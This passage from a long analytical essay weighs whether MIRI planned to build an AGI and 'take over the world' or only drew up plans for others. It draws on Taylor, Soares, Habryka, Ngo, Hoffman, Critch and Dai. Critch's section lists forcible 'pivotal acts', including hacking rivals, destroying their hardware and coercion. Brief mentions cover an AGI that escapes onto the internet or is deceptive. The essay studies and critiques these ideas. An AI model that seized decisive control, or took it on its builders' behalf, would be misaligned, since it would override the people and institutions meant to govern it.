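Soares replied in the comments that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he recognised some of the conversations and felt she had misunderstood him. His best concrete idea at the time had been to align a limited AGI, able to do science and engineering, well enough that it could safely design nanotechnology for a purpose such as copying a human mind. He was not very confident in this idea, and had written at the time that people should have concrete plans without having to believe they will work. He regularly urged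 every AGI research team to consider how it might use its technology to end the acute risk period. When he said "we", he meant humanity rather than MIRI in particular, and he recalled trying to tell Taylor so.

Taylor accepted most of this. She had offered the plan as an example and had not specified which small group would take over, though she thought the comparison with Leverage might have suggested MIRI. She edited her post to link to his comment and say that the group did not have to be MIRI.

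After this exchange, Taylor's and Soares's accounts were similar. Both remembered Soares discussing a route by which people with a limited AGI could gain a decisive technology. Taylor described the result as a small group taking over the world, while Soares described it as ending the acute risk period. Soares's correction was about who the group was. He had said that he did not want to go through old conversations one by one, and he did not discuss the sentence about outpacing the rest of the world.

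Taylor was also less hostile to MIRI than her post's reputation suggests. She thought "taking over the world" might be necessary in some circumstances, for example if others were already attempting it and none of them would set up a tolerable regime. She was worried about several groups each trying to control everything. In 2025, commenting on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, she recalled that MIRI's staff had discussed acts such as melting all GPUs among themselves. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, somebody told her it had to be much bigger than that "to fix the game board". But she said twice that she did not know how much influence MIRI thought it had as an organisation, so even the main source for the accusation does not claim to know that MIRI planned to take over the world itself.

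### The dispute over Taylor's testimony

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known blogger, objected to Taylor's post on different grounds. Taylor had written about her breakdown in late 2017, which she connected with the atmosphere around MIRI and CFAR. Alexander argued that she had left out her association with Michael Vassar, which he considered important. Vassar had run MIRI long before and had since become a severe critic of it, and Alexander believed that Vassar's circle taught people to distrust the institute. If so, her fears had come from MIRI's critics and were not good evidence about MIRI.

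Many readers agreed with Alexander. By the time Taylor answered him in *Occupational Infohazards* in December 2021, the score on her first post had fallen from above 200 to 61, while his comment stood at 382. (An infohazard is information that people consider dangerous to spread.) She replied that she had already felt people around her were behaving harmfully before she talked to Vassar, and that discussing it with him was a relief. She described him as a minor influence among many.

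Two of Taylor's statements in the answer bear directly on MIRI's intentions. She wrote that its leaders had seemed to encourage the view that many AI organisations were on course to destroy the world within twenty years and could not be reasoned with, so "aligned AGI projects including MIRI would have to compete with them". She also described an exchange that implied MIRI already knew of a working AGI design, and that she could come up with one herself fairly quickly just by thinking about it.

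The first of these contradicts Bensinger's 2017 statement that MIRI was not an AGI shop, since it counts MIRI among the projects. It is Taylor's impression of what the leaders were encouraging her to think, and nobody else has confirmed it. The second is weaker, because Taylor inferred it from what somebody had implied, and she called the statements she had been given "ridiculous". A manager might have made such statements to stress how dangerous new ideas were.

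Alexander's objection weakens the case less than the votes suggest. He disputed what had caused Taylor's illness, and even if he was right, that does not change what Soares said to her about nanotechnology. Soares, who took part in those conversations, has confirmed the outline. The objection matters more for the claims that depend on Taylor's understanding of what people meant, because someone who has learned to distrust an organisation tends to interpret its remarks in the worst way. Those are also the claims that would make MIRI a builder. Others have supported only the parts of her testimony that are compatible with MIRI's own account.

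### The argument from continuity

The dispute resumed in July 2024 in the comments on Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, argued that people concerned with AI safety tend to act in ways that increase their own power. The commenter interstice wrote that until recently MIRI's default plan had been to "obtain god-like AI and use it to take over the world".

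When Habryka objected, interstice made a narrower argument. In its early years MIRI had openly planned to be the one using the AI, and it had gradually moved to talking about what someone with a powerful AI could do. But if MIRI had somehow built one first, interstice argued, Yudkowsky would hardly have given it to the American government, which he regarded as incompetent, or to the AI laboratories, which he regarded as reckless. The obvious remaining choices were to use it or to pass it to successors he had picked. Yudkowsky's private document of November 2017 gives this some support, since he wrote that success more or less required trusting him or Soares.

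Habryka compared such reasoning to predicting what a president will do from essays the president wrote in high school. Tyre thought the comparison far too strong. In his view, MIRI's outlook had been continuous since it meant to build a single dominant AI and "optimize" the universe. Its leaders had repeatedly found an intermediate step harder than they had hoped and chosen an easier one. They first gave up on a sovereign AI in favor of a limited one that would perform a pivotal act, and around 2021 they gave up on that in favor of an international ban. He thought their final goal was still to implement CEV or something like it.

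Another participant suggested an amendment, and said that Yudkowsky wanted somebody eventually to turn on an AI that followed CEV and did not care who did. At first he had thought this most likely to happen if he built the AI himself, but he later stopped thinking so. Tyre agreed, but replied that we can infer little from a change of method about what MIRI would do if it suddenly had such an AI and could verify that it was aligned. He expected MIRI to turn it on, knowing that the AI would gain decisive power, end the danger from other projects and reshape the world. As far as he knew, MIRI had never said that it once planned to do this and had come to see it as wrong. Tyre asked Habryka for any specific disavowal of the institute's views after 2004, and accepted that one would outweigh everything else.

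When MIRI explained its turn to policy, it did not call its earlier plan wrong in principle, which supports Tyre's claim about what its leaders would find permissible. But an organisation that drops a plan because it cannot work has little reason to condemn it, and MIRI wrote at the time that it should simply ditch any old belief or strategy that proved wrong. The omission is much weaker evidence that its leaders were trying to bring the situation about.

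Tyre also drew on Yudkowsky's fiction, which many people in this community have read. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his retelling of the children's books, the hero calls world domination "such an ugly phrase" and prefers "world optimization". Fans had the line printed on T-shirts. In his short story *The Sword of Good*, the hero, Hirou, decides that somebody must cast the spell of ultimate power to end the world's evils. He tells the caster that he does not trust him either, but does not expect to find "anyone better". Tyre concluded that MIRI favoured taking over the world if it could get the power.

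Yudkowsky's stories are unreliable evidence of MIRI's plans, and Tyre conceded that their heroes mostly fight death and other natural evils, and only sometimes human governments. The stories are better evidence of what the community admired, but even that evidence is ambiguous. Hirou lets another man take the power instead of taking it himself, because the alternative seems worse. His choice closely resembles both MIRI's own account of its plan and what its critics find alarming.

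Tyre thought the "optimization" in the early plan would involve drastic political change. He asked the others whether, when they read Yudkowsky's essays years before, they had pictured a Friendly AI leaving the governments of North Korea and Saudi Arabia in place, or letting factory farms continue. He expected it to dismantle most of the world's major governments, probably by persuasion, and thought the United States government would be right to feel threatened. One commenter objected that an AI that did such things against most people's wishes would not be Friendly. Tyre answered that the standard was what people would want if they knew far more, regardless of what they said now. He thought the results would horrify most people, perhaps including him, though he was unsure whether people's better-informed wishes would agree with one another at all.

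This is why he did not think CEV would reassure outsiders. He considered it a sincere attempt to serve everyone, and less power-seeking than demanding power for oneself. But he compared MIRI, which was indifferent about who built the AI, to communists who did not mind who built it "as long as they properly align it to Marxist doctrine". Hanson had raised a similar objection in 2008.

Tyre thought MIRI's plan from about 2004 to 2016 could be described without exaggeration as eventually taking over the world. In his account, MIRI was trying from 2016 to find the least power that would do one necessary job, and he warned that using the same phrase for both plans confused matters. Interstice thought the phrase still fitted the later plan, with some rhetorical licence. On Tyre's dating, the most serious form of the accusation was already out of date when MIRI published its strategy in 2017.

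Accounts differ on whether MIRI still hoped to build the limited system itself. One participant recalled that after machine learning took off, MIRI plainly lacked the computing power and engineers to compete, and that somebody had confirmed it was not trying to. He could not say how much of this was due to principle and how much to inability. Habryka, the most persistent critic of the accusation, made some concessions in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. After rereading the old arguments, he was more convinced than before that people had seriously proposed "just going and building it". He also found it plausible that building played a larger part in MIRI's strategy during its four or five years of confidential research, a period he understood much less well, and suggested that MIRI had possibly been attempting "to maybe just build an aligned AI system" before it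 saw that this would not work. He could not rule out that MIRI had meant to build such a system, but he did not think it likely and objected to people treating it as a known fact.

Dai guessed that people at MIRI may have had different intentions, with Yudkowsky both the most influential and the most eager to be personally involved in building a world-altering AI. That would reconcile these accounts, because someone could spend years around MIRI's researchers, as Habryka did, and rarely encounter the ambition that critics describe. Dai had no documents to support the guess for the years after 2013 and was not much inclined to look for them, since the post was about the older plan.

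## The case that MIRI was drawing up a plan for others

MIRI's defenders accept that it wanted somebody to build a world-changing AI. They say that by the time of the 2017 documents, it was working out how whoever ended up building one could make it go well. Bensinger and Soares made this distinction while working at MIRI, but Habryka has defended it at greatest length, first in the 2024 discussion and again under Dai's post in 2025.

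Habryka says MIRI's researchers had three aims during the decade he spent around them: to make technical progress on alignment, to create a large public field that could contribute to it, and to improve the judgment of the people who would one day make the high-stakes decisions about AGI. He had picked up the same strategy from Yudkowsky's online essays, so he thought it must be old. Building an AGI is not among these aims, and the third implies that other people would make the important decisions.

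Another commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, who read those essays around 2011 and moved to the Bay Area in 2015, remembered the plan similarly. In this account, nobody could stop AI research from accelerating, so the useful work was to develop the concepts that a field close to AGI would need to build a minimal AGI that could shut down further AI research. Under this plan, the AI field would build the AGI using ideas from theorists like MIRI's, though the commenter now thinks the reasoning had many important flaws.

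When MIRI asked for money in December 2017, it said it hoped its long-term role would be to give AGI developers "an easier and clearer shot" at making the first systems safe. It also said it was generally on good terms with leading and rising developer groups. Some of its donors had supported it since it promised to build a Friendly AI itself, so it had no obvious reason to play down any such ambition to them, though it did have a reason to play it down to developers, who could also read the appeal.

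### The blueprint

Habryka denied in 2024 that MIRI had been trying to accumulate power. In his view, MIRI wanted to "design a blueprint for a governance agency", which is quite different from taking charge of the agency. The institution or project in the blueprint would have highly conditional power, which MIRI would not wield.

He applied the same reasoning to advice. Somebody who asks the United States government to use AI to stop anyone from building a more dangerous one gains almost nothing personally, beyond a citizen's negligible share in the country's power. Somebody who asks an AI company to do this does not end up running the company. Habryka agreed that MIRI would have been grabbing power if it had deployed such a system on its own initiative. But he had only seen its staff openly discuss what a person with access to a leading model should ideally do. In 2025 he called the difference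 between the two "a huge enormous gulf". He wanted the advice to reach somebody with as much legitimacy as possible who was going to build very powerful AI anyway, and said he gave such advice all the time himself.

Another participant in the 2024 discussion compared MIRI to a blacksmith whose customer asks for a sword to kill the king and take the realm. The smith makes it for his usual price. He has helped someone else seek power, but it would be odd to say that he sought power himself. The participant added that MIRI and its customer might disagree about many things, so the two need not be allies.

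The blacksmith is hardly innocent, since he knows what the sword is for. But he is less involved than MIRI was, because he did not spend years arguing that somebody must remove the king, and he did not set conditions for who could be trusted with the sword. The comparison rebuts the accusation that MIRI wanted power for itself, but not most of the other accusations.

Habryka's comparison depends on MIRI having expected others to carry out its plan. He said that designing a blueprint is not a power-seeking move, "especially if you expect other people to implement it". Whether MIRI expected this is disputed, so the comparison explains the defence without proving it. Yudkowsky's private remark about trusting him or Soares weakens the comparison. Somebody who designs an agency and believes he is one of very few people fit to fill its most important post is still closely tied to it, even if it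 belongs to others.

### Old writings and present aims

Habryka defended his comparison between MIRI's early writings and a president's high-school essays. He said he would be very annoyed if people attributed to him views from his own essays that he had told them he no longer held.

This is a good objection to any use of the founders' earliest aims, which MIRI says it dropped around 2003. But Yudkowsky was renouncing the rush to build smarter-than-human AI of any kind. His renunciation does not cover the plan to build a carefully designed one, which he adopted afterwards and was still calling the institute's job in the talk posted in 2011.

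Habryka also expected that Yudkowsky, given the chance to build an AGI, would think very hard about how others would respond and make commitments in advance, which others could check, about how the AI would be used. These commitments would rule out letting the builder simply take over the world. Habryka's reasons were that Yudkowsky had stressed the value of a visibly neutral goal for the AI, often complained about people who pursued personal objectives under the name of alignment, and was now campaigning for a halt that would give him no power. Habryka had also talked to many of MIRI's employees, and he offered to bet on what they would say. Interstice, who had made the accusation, took up the offer in private.

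The campaign for a halt is the least helpful of these reasons. MIRI turned to it after losing hope in the technical work, so it cannot show what Yudkowsky would have done with a working design in 2017. The commitments are also hard to find in that year's documents. The private document required a project's leaders to commit to something like CEV, but the public outline did not bind anybody.

### Whether a neutral goal makes the builder unimportant

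Part of the defence is that the AI's goal would be neutral. If an AI does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, its builders get no special share of the future, and it should not matter who switches it on. An institute that believed this would have little reason to insist on building the AI itself.

Arbital argues that CEV is the least objectionable choice by asking what a builder could do that would be "less like being a jerk". By its account, a builder is being a jerk if he reasons that every choice of goal is selfish and so declares himself God-Emperor of the Universe, if he gives everybody a volcano lair because he thinks volcano lairs are neat, or if he consults only the considered wishes of his friends.

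People can accept such a procedure while they disagree about what it will produce. In Arbital's example, one scientist believes an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and another believes it is a million times lighter. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and both would dislike a compromise. But they could agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence by rules they both accept. Similarly, Alice will find it hard to persuade Carol that an AI should follow Alice's considered wishes rather than Bob's. The obvious choice for all of them is to include everyone, and it is easiest to agree on this before anybody knows the result.

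The procedure is also meant to protect minorities. Yudkowsky wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Stopping the AI from doing something should also take less agreement than making it act. Under these rules, animal-rights activists would not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because they would care a great deal and most people would have little to gain from hurting animals.

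One participant in the 2024 discussion had once taken the argument much further, assuming that human minds are so alike that an AI aligned with almost anyone, even Xi Jinping, would turn out well compared with an unaligned one. He was not sure whether MIRI had ever held this view or whether he had pieced it together from fragments.

Tyre meant his comparison with communists to show that neutrality reassures only people who already trust the process. He added that virtually every existing group should expect CEV to conflict with its present values. Yudkowsky had seen a version of the problem in 2004, when he wrote that a person trying to help a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people guess badly at one another's deeper wishes and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He also argued that nobody should believe a politician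 who claims to follow Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. Yudkowsky thought an AI needed different precautions, since it could look inside Fred's mind. But Fred has to decide whether to allow the project before the AI exists, when he has only the word of its builders, who are in much the same position as the politician.

The builders would also have more influence over the result than the argument suggests. Arbital acknowledges that CEV may lose its advantage of not tempting the programmers if anyone checks its results. A team that checks them could reject any it dislikes, but skipping the check would mean trusting an untested program with the future of the world.

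The rules for combining people's wishes can make an enormous difference. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a kind of parliament in which different moral views bargain, and if they cannot agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that if 1% of the population really wanted to create a hell for everyone else, they could use these rules to take the entire future. Suppose hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. If bargaining fails, everyone else has a 99% chance of at most +1 and a 1% chance of −100, so their expected value is slightly below zero at best. They would do better to hand over all the world's resources in exchange for a promise not to create hell.

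Yudkowsky accepted this in a 2023 note. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that ordinary humans probably should not try. This undermines the claim that it does not matter who switches the AI on. Two teams could sincerely build what they each called CEV and produce completely different futures. MIRI could still say that it cared about competence and not about who the builders were, but if hardly anyone is competent, requiring competence comes close to specifying who the builders must be.

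Arbital reserves CEV for a project's second AI, so by 2017 the argument also applied only to a later stage of the plan. The first AI would be a task AGI, and outsiders would have to trust its operators to keep a promise once nobody could force them to.

A neutral goal also does not reveal who MIRI expected to build the AI. In the 2004 paper that proposed the neutral goal, Yudkowsky assumed that he would be one of the builders. He explained that he was describing his "current plans" in case he solved the harder technical problems, and he imagined a team that would raise the money, find the people and launch a superintelligence before anyone else did.

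### What MIRI could afford

MIRI's finances support its defenders better than its philosophy does. MIRI spent $1.73 million in 2016. It forecast spending of $2.1 million to $2.5 million for 2017 but spent only about $1.9 million, after more research staff left than it had expected. It expected its budget to reach $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019 if it made the ten or so hires it wanted, mostly software engineers.

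MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) put the total raised at $2,504,625 from 358 donors, about twice the highest of its three targets. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $763,970 of this, and two-thirds of the money came in cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy had already paid MIRI $1.25 million in October. Hiring was harder, and in November MIRI (2018) reported a net gain of only two research staff towards its goal of ten, which it still thought was achievable.

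MIRI was too small to compete with DeepMind at building large AI systems. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, partly playing devil's advocate, guessed that Demis Hassabis had never seen MIRI as a rival. Byrnes thought Hassabis expected MIRI to fail to build powerful AI and saw it as a safety group whose work was irrelevant to making AI more capable.

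MIRI's plans for more money are better evidence of its intentions than its small budget. MIRI wrote that with ten times the funding, it could recruit faster by offering well-paid trial periods and searching more widely for candidates. It said that if it had more than it could use for hiring, it would probably start new projects to address the danger from AI in other ways. It did not mention computing power, though a group that hoped to overtake the leading laboratories would have wanted a great deal of it.

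MIRI's budget was too small to win the race by DeepMind's methods, but it could still have hoped for a shortcut, because its leaders had long thought that ideas mattered more than hardware. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that greater computing power made it easier to wipe out humanity by accident but did not help at all with Friendly AI. On that view, a few exceptional people might succeed where a rich company could not, and having only two million dollars a year would be no reason to give up. In its 2017 appeal, MIRI still thought that a small startup might build the first AGI, depending partly on how much capital the early systems required.

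### The closed years and the switch of 2016

Habryka concedes that he knows least about the confidential years, which matter most. Writing in 2025, he also allowed that the critics' description might fit the time before he met MIRI's researchers, about a decade earlier. His testimony is therefore most useful for the short period between then and the start of the secrecy, and for the years after MIRI began to give up on the research. Taylor, who worked at MIRI for much of the earlier period, formed a different impression.

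Habryka also offered a different kind of defence, based on what may have happened in private. He recalled a prediction that the researcher Carl Shulman had made about fourteen years earlier. Shulman argued that a main purpose of a small Friendly AI team was to have people who could stop, and who would abandon a design if they could not show that it was safe. Habryka thought MIRI had done this when it dropped its confidential research. If so, MIRI deserves credit for restraint, but it was still trying to build AI itself until it stopped. This defence therefore does not support the claim that MIRI was only drawing up plans for others, and Habryka did not use it that way.

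Tyre recalled that MIRI deliberately switched around 2016 from a sovereign AI to a task AGI, but this does not settle the matter either. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he described the new aim as a minimal AI for science and engineering that would accept correction from its operators. They would use it to stabilise the world, and a team of researchers, probably copied into computers, could then solve the full problem at leisure. Dai believed that this more limited plan lasted well beyond 2013, probably into the time when Habryka got to know MIRI.

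The switch changed what kind of AI MIRI wanted, but not necessarily who would build it. In 2025 Tyre used the word "design" for both plans, which fits the blueprint account. In 2024 he had described the later plan as working out enough of alignment, building the limited AGI and deploying it, without saying who would build it. In its public outline, MIRI assigned the last two steps to an adequate project run by others. Taylor had the impression that MIRI was one of the projects that would have to compete.

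Tyre's explanation for the switch supports the defenders' case more than the switch itself does. He thought MIRI had changed its aim because deep learning, the method behind systems such as AlphaGo, showed that people might build AGI by fairly brute-force means, without a deep understanding of intelligence. That left too little time to make a sovereign AI safe. It also removed much of the advantage that a small group of gifted theorists might have had over a company with thousands of processors. MIRI therefore had good reason by 2017 to expect somebody else to build the first AGI, although that year it also began hiring engineers for research it would soon stop publishing.

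## The case that good intentions do not answer the charge

Most of the argument about MIRI is over what its leaders wanted and who they expected to carry it out. Some critics think these questions matter less than both sides suppose. They hold that a plan for one group to act on everyone's behalf is objectionable even if the planners are sincere, and perhaps even if they mean to let someone else carry it out.

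Richard Ngo and the blogger Ben Hoffman made this kind of argument about whole movements, without singling out MIRI. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, made it about any institution that prepares for a pivotal act. Wei Dai made it about MIRI's plan as it stood around 2013.

### How it looks from outside

In July 2024 Ngo claimed that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. He deliberately left motive out of the definition. His examples were raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, trying to control how people shape an AI's values, preferring people who worry about AI for jobs and grants, keeping research and models private, and recruiting students. He accepted that everyone has to do some of this to get anything done. But he thought the safety community did more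 of it than most advocacy groups, because it judges actions by their results, feels unusually responsible for the outcome, and concentrates on a small elite with similar motives.

MIRI in 2017 fits several of these examples even without a secret plan. It was raising money, building relationships with the leading laboratories and starting to withhold research. CEV was a proposal about what an AI should value.

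Ngo's second claim was that the world has strong defences against people who seem to be gathering power. An outsider cannot easily tell a group that wants power for good reasons from one that invented the reasons afterwards, because both act in much the same way, so it makes sense to ignore the reasons and look at who ends up stronger. His examples of the resulting backlash included attacks on billionaire funding, conspiratorial journalism, and the question of "whose values" an aligned AI would follow.

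He also expected the stakes to rise. People who take AGI seriously early can make investments that bring them far more power later. But once everyone sees that control of AI matters, people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in, making any safety strategy that depends on gaining power harder to carry out. He recommended work the public could recognise as legitimate, such as informing people or preventing power from becoming too concentrated. He thought decision-makers' competence mattered more than whether they already worried about AI, since the danger would become more obvious to them with time.

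Ngo applied this to MIRI in the comments, where others were arguing over whether "take over the world" fairly described a pivotal act. He said they were missing his point, which was that MIRI had been trying to accumulate a lot of power and had promised to use it in the right way, but that such a promise is largely irrelevant to how society reacts. He added that the power MIRI wanted was too strange to provoke most of the usual defences, though it did lead some people to call the group a cult.

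Elsewhere in the same discussion, Habryka said that neither MIRI nor Lightcone, the organisation through which he runs LessWrong, was very power-seeking in this sense. Ngo agreed about Lightcone but not about present-day MIRI, because it campaigns for policies that strongly centralise power. He was uncertain about MIRI in the past, which is hard to reconcile with his flat statement that it had tried to accumulate a lot of power.

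Several commenters disputed the general argument. One asked whether the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society had sought power any less than the AI safety movement. Ngo replied that he had written "most" advocacy groups, not all, and added that AI safety also stood out for its rapid growth. Another thought that society resists only some kinds of power-seeking, citing the Gates Foundation as a body that influences technology and deals with dozens of governments. A third pointed out that environmentalists were bound to meet a backlash, since nobody likes new costs. By the same reasoning, people who want to restrict AI will anger those they restrict, however cooperatively they go about it.

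Ngo worked at OpenAI, and he added a note saying so after a commenter complained that he had left it out. Another reader thanked him for the note but still found the situation odd, because OpenAI was, in this reader's view, trying to acquire drastically more power than any company in history, and much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop OpenAI. Ngo had written that the public already expects companies to seek power. His position does not make his argument wrong, but it shows how selectively the label "power-seeking" can be applied.

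The more serious weakness for the dispute about MIRI is that the label "power-seeking" is so broad. It applies both to a project that would disable the world's AI chips and to a charity that asks governments for a treaty. Ngo thought that actions that were power-seeking in his sense had downsides people might overlook, not that they were necessarily bad ideas. His argument explains why MIRI's assurances about its motives have convinced so few outsiders, but it does not show that the plan was wrong.

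### From responsibility to control

Ngo later added what he thought might be the most important practical lesson of his post. He wrote that people who believe it is their job to "ensure" that things go well will be inclined to control others, who might otherwise be unreasonable enough to spoil the plan. Their attempts backfire, which worries them more, so they seek still more control. He recommended instead making contributions that improve the odds if the rest of the world cooperates.

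Hoffman had worked out a similar idea in more detail in *Against responsibility* (2017), which is about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. He thought many of its members acted as though each was personally responsible for everything that happened. One problem is that this counts the same responsibility many times over, but he was more concerned with how it makes people behave.

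He began with a cup of coffee bought with money that could have fed a poor family for a day. A person who is responsible for everything can justify the coffee only by the good that comes of drinking it, and in that sense owns nothing. The same reasoning applies to money that other people waste. Suppose Alice gives to a charity for rare diseases in cute puppies and Bob gives to one that prevents malaria. Anyone who could move money from Alice to Bob should apparently do so, even if that person is Bob. Bob has given up any right to keep his own resources from a better use, so he has no principled reason to respect Alice's right to hers.

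Hoffman argued that well-meaning people who reason like this feel obliged to bring as many decisions as possible under their own control or, if somebody else seems better suited, to transfer what control they can to that person. This matters for MIRI's defence because, on this view, supporting another group's bid for control can come from the same attitude as making one's own. Hoffman would not be much impressed by Habryka's distinction between using an AI and advising others how to use it.

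Hoffman summarised the resulting plan as two steps, first acquiring control over everything and then optimising it for the good of all sentient beings. The first step would serve almost any goal, so many others will attempt it, and they will all be opponents. He thought nobody would ever reach the second step, and that people should expect to affect the world through their means and not their ends. The means include treating other people as threats, withholding information they might misuse, and telling them whatever will produce the right behaviour. People treated this way learn to distrust the planners and defend themselves, which makes cooperation even harder.

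He did not think well-meaning people could avoid this by recognising one another and seeking power together, since anybody can claim to be acquiring power for the greater good. When Roman emperors divided their empire with a colleague, the two halves often behaved like rival states, even if the rulers were close relatives. Yudkowsky's private 2017 list has the same weakness. It required a project's leaders to commit to something like CEV, and a dishonest leader could easily have claimed to do so.

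The two steps are close to MIRI's early plan for a sovereign AI, although Hoffman did not mention it. He told his readers to doubt that they could win a struggle for control "without some massive advantage", but MIRI's leaders thought the first AGI would provide one. If it really gave its owners an unbeatable lead, they might reach the second step after all. Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated in 2008 whether it would. Hoffman's prediction of failure depends on the answer, but his account of what happens to people along the way does not.

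Commenters objected that Hoffman's target was not really a moral theory. One pointed out that people can be responsible only for what they can affect, and that consequentialists have long had ways to account for trust, reputation and cooperation. Hoffman agreed that some of these ways were promising, but said he was criticising what he saw people do rather than the arguments of the best philosophers.

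Another commenter asked Hoffman whether he also opposed people who work out what is valuable and persuade everyone to take responsibility for it together. Hoffman replied that he objected to reducing other people's ability to act so that more decisions go through oneself. He added that even this was "not always the wrong choice", though it was always very unfortunate. His objection does not apply to MIRI's published advice to developers, but it does apply to a pivotal act that stopped everyone else from building AGI, since the whole purpose of such an act is to take a choice away from other people. On Hoffman's own terms, the act might still be justified.

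### What the intention does to a project

Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) gives the most detailed argument about what happens inside such a group. He asked readers to imagine an institution that wants to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. He counted a method as forcible if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or public communication norms, even if nobody is hurt. The institution could hack its competitors and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flood the media with automated campaigns against them, or show that it could do these things and tell them to close "or else".

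The institution in his example need not plan to do this itself, and might instead be looking for a way for "someone else you'll later identify and ally with" to do it. His criticism therefore applies to MIRI even if its defenders' account is correct, provided that the act MIRI had in mind was forcible. Disabling the world's AI chips, the stand-in Yudkowsky used in public, would be forcible.

Critch expected trouble to start with hiring. The institution needs people who will at least tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and such people find it hard to cooperate honestly with neighbouring organisations, which then stop wanting to help. As the team grows, its members know one another less well, and a new employee who questions the plan looks like someone who might betray it. If the team obtains a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut it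 down or defend themselves. He thought this would make it hard to prevent rash acts that increased the danger to everyone.

The evidence about MIRI supports this only in part. In 2017 MIRI said it was generally on good terms with AGI developers, so its relations with them had evidently not collapsed. Taylor remembered a rule that staff were not to ask about each other's work, which resembles the mistrust Critch predicted, but fear of leaks would explain it just as well. Yudkowsky's private document fits the prediction better, because technical leaders who are ready to erase the disks are preparing for their own board to betray them.

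Critch also described how such an intention affects rivals. Employees change jobs and talk, so other companies learn that a competitor is prepared to break into their property. They may fear for their physical safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and injure people. They also see that whoever finishes first will decide how much control everyone else keeps and whose ideas about safety prevail. This encourages them to hurry and take risks. The intention can therefore cause the race its holders wanted to end, years before any of them has an AGI. The danger was smaller with MIRI, which had no AGI and little money, than it would be with a leading laboratory that took MIRI's advice.

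He then turned to the reasoning behind such plans, which he had heard from dozens of people. AGI could cause human extinction. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets the other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepted the first step, and the second if "the first group" was changed to "the world". He rejected the conclusion because it assumes that the group must do everything itself. He argued that a company developing AGI will probably develop other surprising abilities first, and can show them to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger and who can then help regulate the technology.

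When he pressed people who made the argument, some turned out to be joking, but at least a dozen were serious. They told him that laboratories should of course shut each other down by force, because otherwise nobody would do it.

Critch objected to AGI developers planning to destroy hardware, not to the technology for doing it. He thought humanity should develop ways to disable computers in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. But an AGI that carries out a large attack might be deceptive or misaligned in ways its makers had not understood, and the developers are the people whose rivals have the most to fear. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he conceded that involving more institutions requires more coordination, but thought it might still be more practical.

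Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the people Critch criticised were much more pessimistic about politics and had made no logical mistake. Someone who believes no government will listen gains nothing by saying the matter is a job for the United Nations, and as one commenter put it, "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The same commenter agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive acts is harmful, and thought it was perhaps worst to urge them on laboratories over which one has little influence. MIRI's defenders give it a role uncomfortably close to that.

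Another reader attacked the second step, which Critch had accepted. The reader argued that a safe AI might protect people without stopping anyone else, for example by producing vaccines quickly or by deterring other AIs from attacking. The reader later conceded that this argument has a major limitation, because safety takes time and less careful projects might overtake a careful one. In a separate discussion, a critic of Critch welcomed the idea of spreading the work over many institutions but did not want people to shun the concept of a pivotal act.

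The reply about pessimism is a good one, and it moves the disagreement to whether outsiders can be persuaded in time. Yudkowsky had been pessimistic about this since at least 2008. MIRI has since turned to persuading governments, much as Critch recommended, but it said it did so because it had lost hope in the research.

### Dai's case that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy

Dai argued in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that there were good reasons at the time to reject MIRI's plan, as it stood around 2013, to build a sovereign AI, even without knowing how hard the technical problem was. His reasons do not depend on anybody's motives, and they conflict with the usual explanation of why the plan failed, which is that MIRI's leaders made a reasonable bet and lost because alignment turned out to be harder than they had hoped.

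Dai's first objection was philosophical. The builders of a sovereign AI have to take a position on metaethics, the study of what it means for something to be good, and Dai thought Yudkowsky was far too confident in his own theory. He compared writing such a theory into an AI on a deadline, when most professional philosophers think it mistaken, to inventing one's own encryption scheme. Experts warn programmers against doing that because they seldom see the flaws in their own schemes.

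One commenter asked why anyone should defer to professional philosophers if academic philosophy rewards the wrong things and makes little progress. The commenter then gave much of the answer, which is that being confident that nearly everyone else is wrong is different from being confident of having found the truth.

Dai's second reason was that some safety problems are "illegible", so a team may fail to notice them or be unable to make others see them. Dai argued that a small team had little chance of finding all of these in time. Even if alignment was easy and had no hidden traps, the team would not have been justified in feeling sure of that. The plan was therefore pointless if the team was cautious enough never to switch the AI on, and reckless if it would have done so anyway. Dai admitted that the term "illegible" was new, but thought the possibility of hidden traps should have been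 obvious to MIRI.

He also objected that success would have given a small group the power to alter or destroy the world "somewhere along the way", even if they later gave it up. He argued that most people would not have trusted MIRI or any similar group with this if they had known about it, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules to proceed. He compared this with a recent public statement whose signatories want nobody to build superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

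Finally, Dai argued that the plan predictably inspired others to join the race, including OpenAI and DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg had heard Yudkowsky speak about AGI in 2000. He said the plan also made it very hard for people who wanted a pause to attract attention and money. A commenter asked for evidence of this second effect, and Dai's post gives none.

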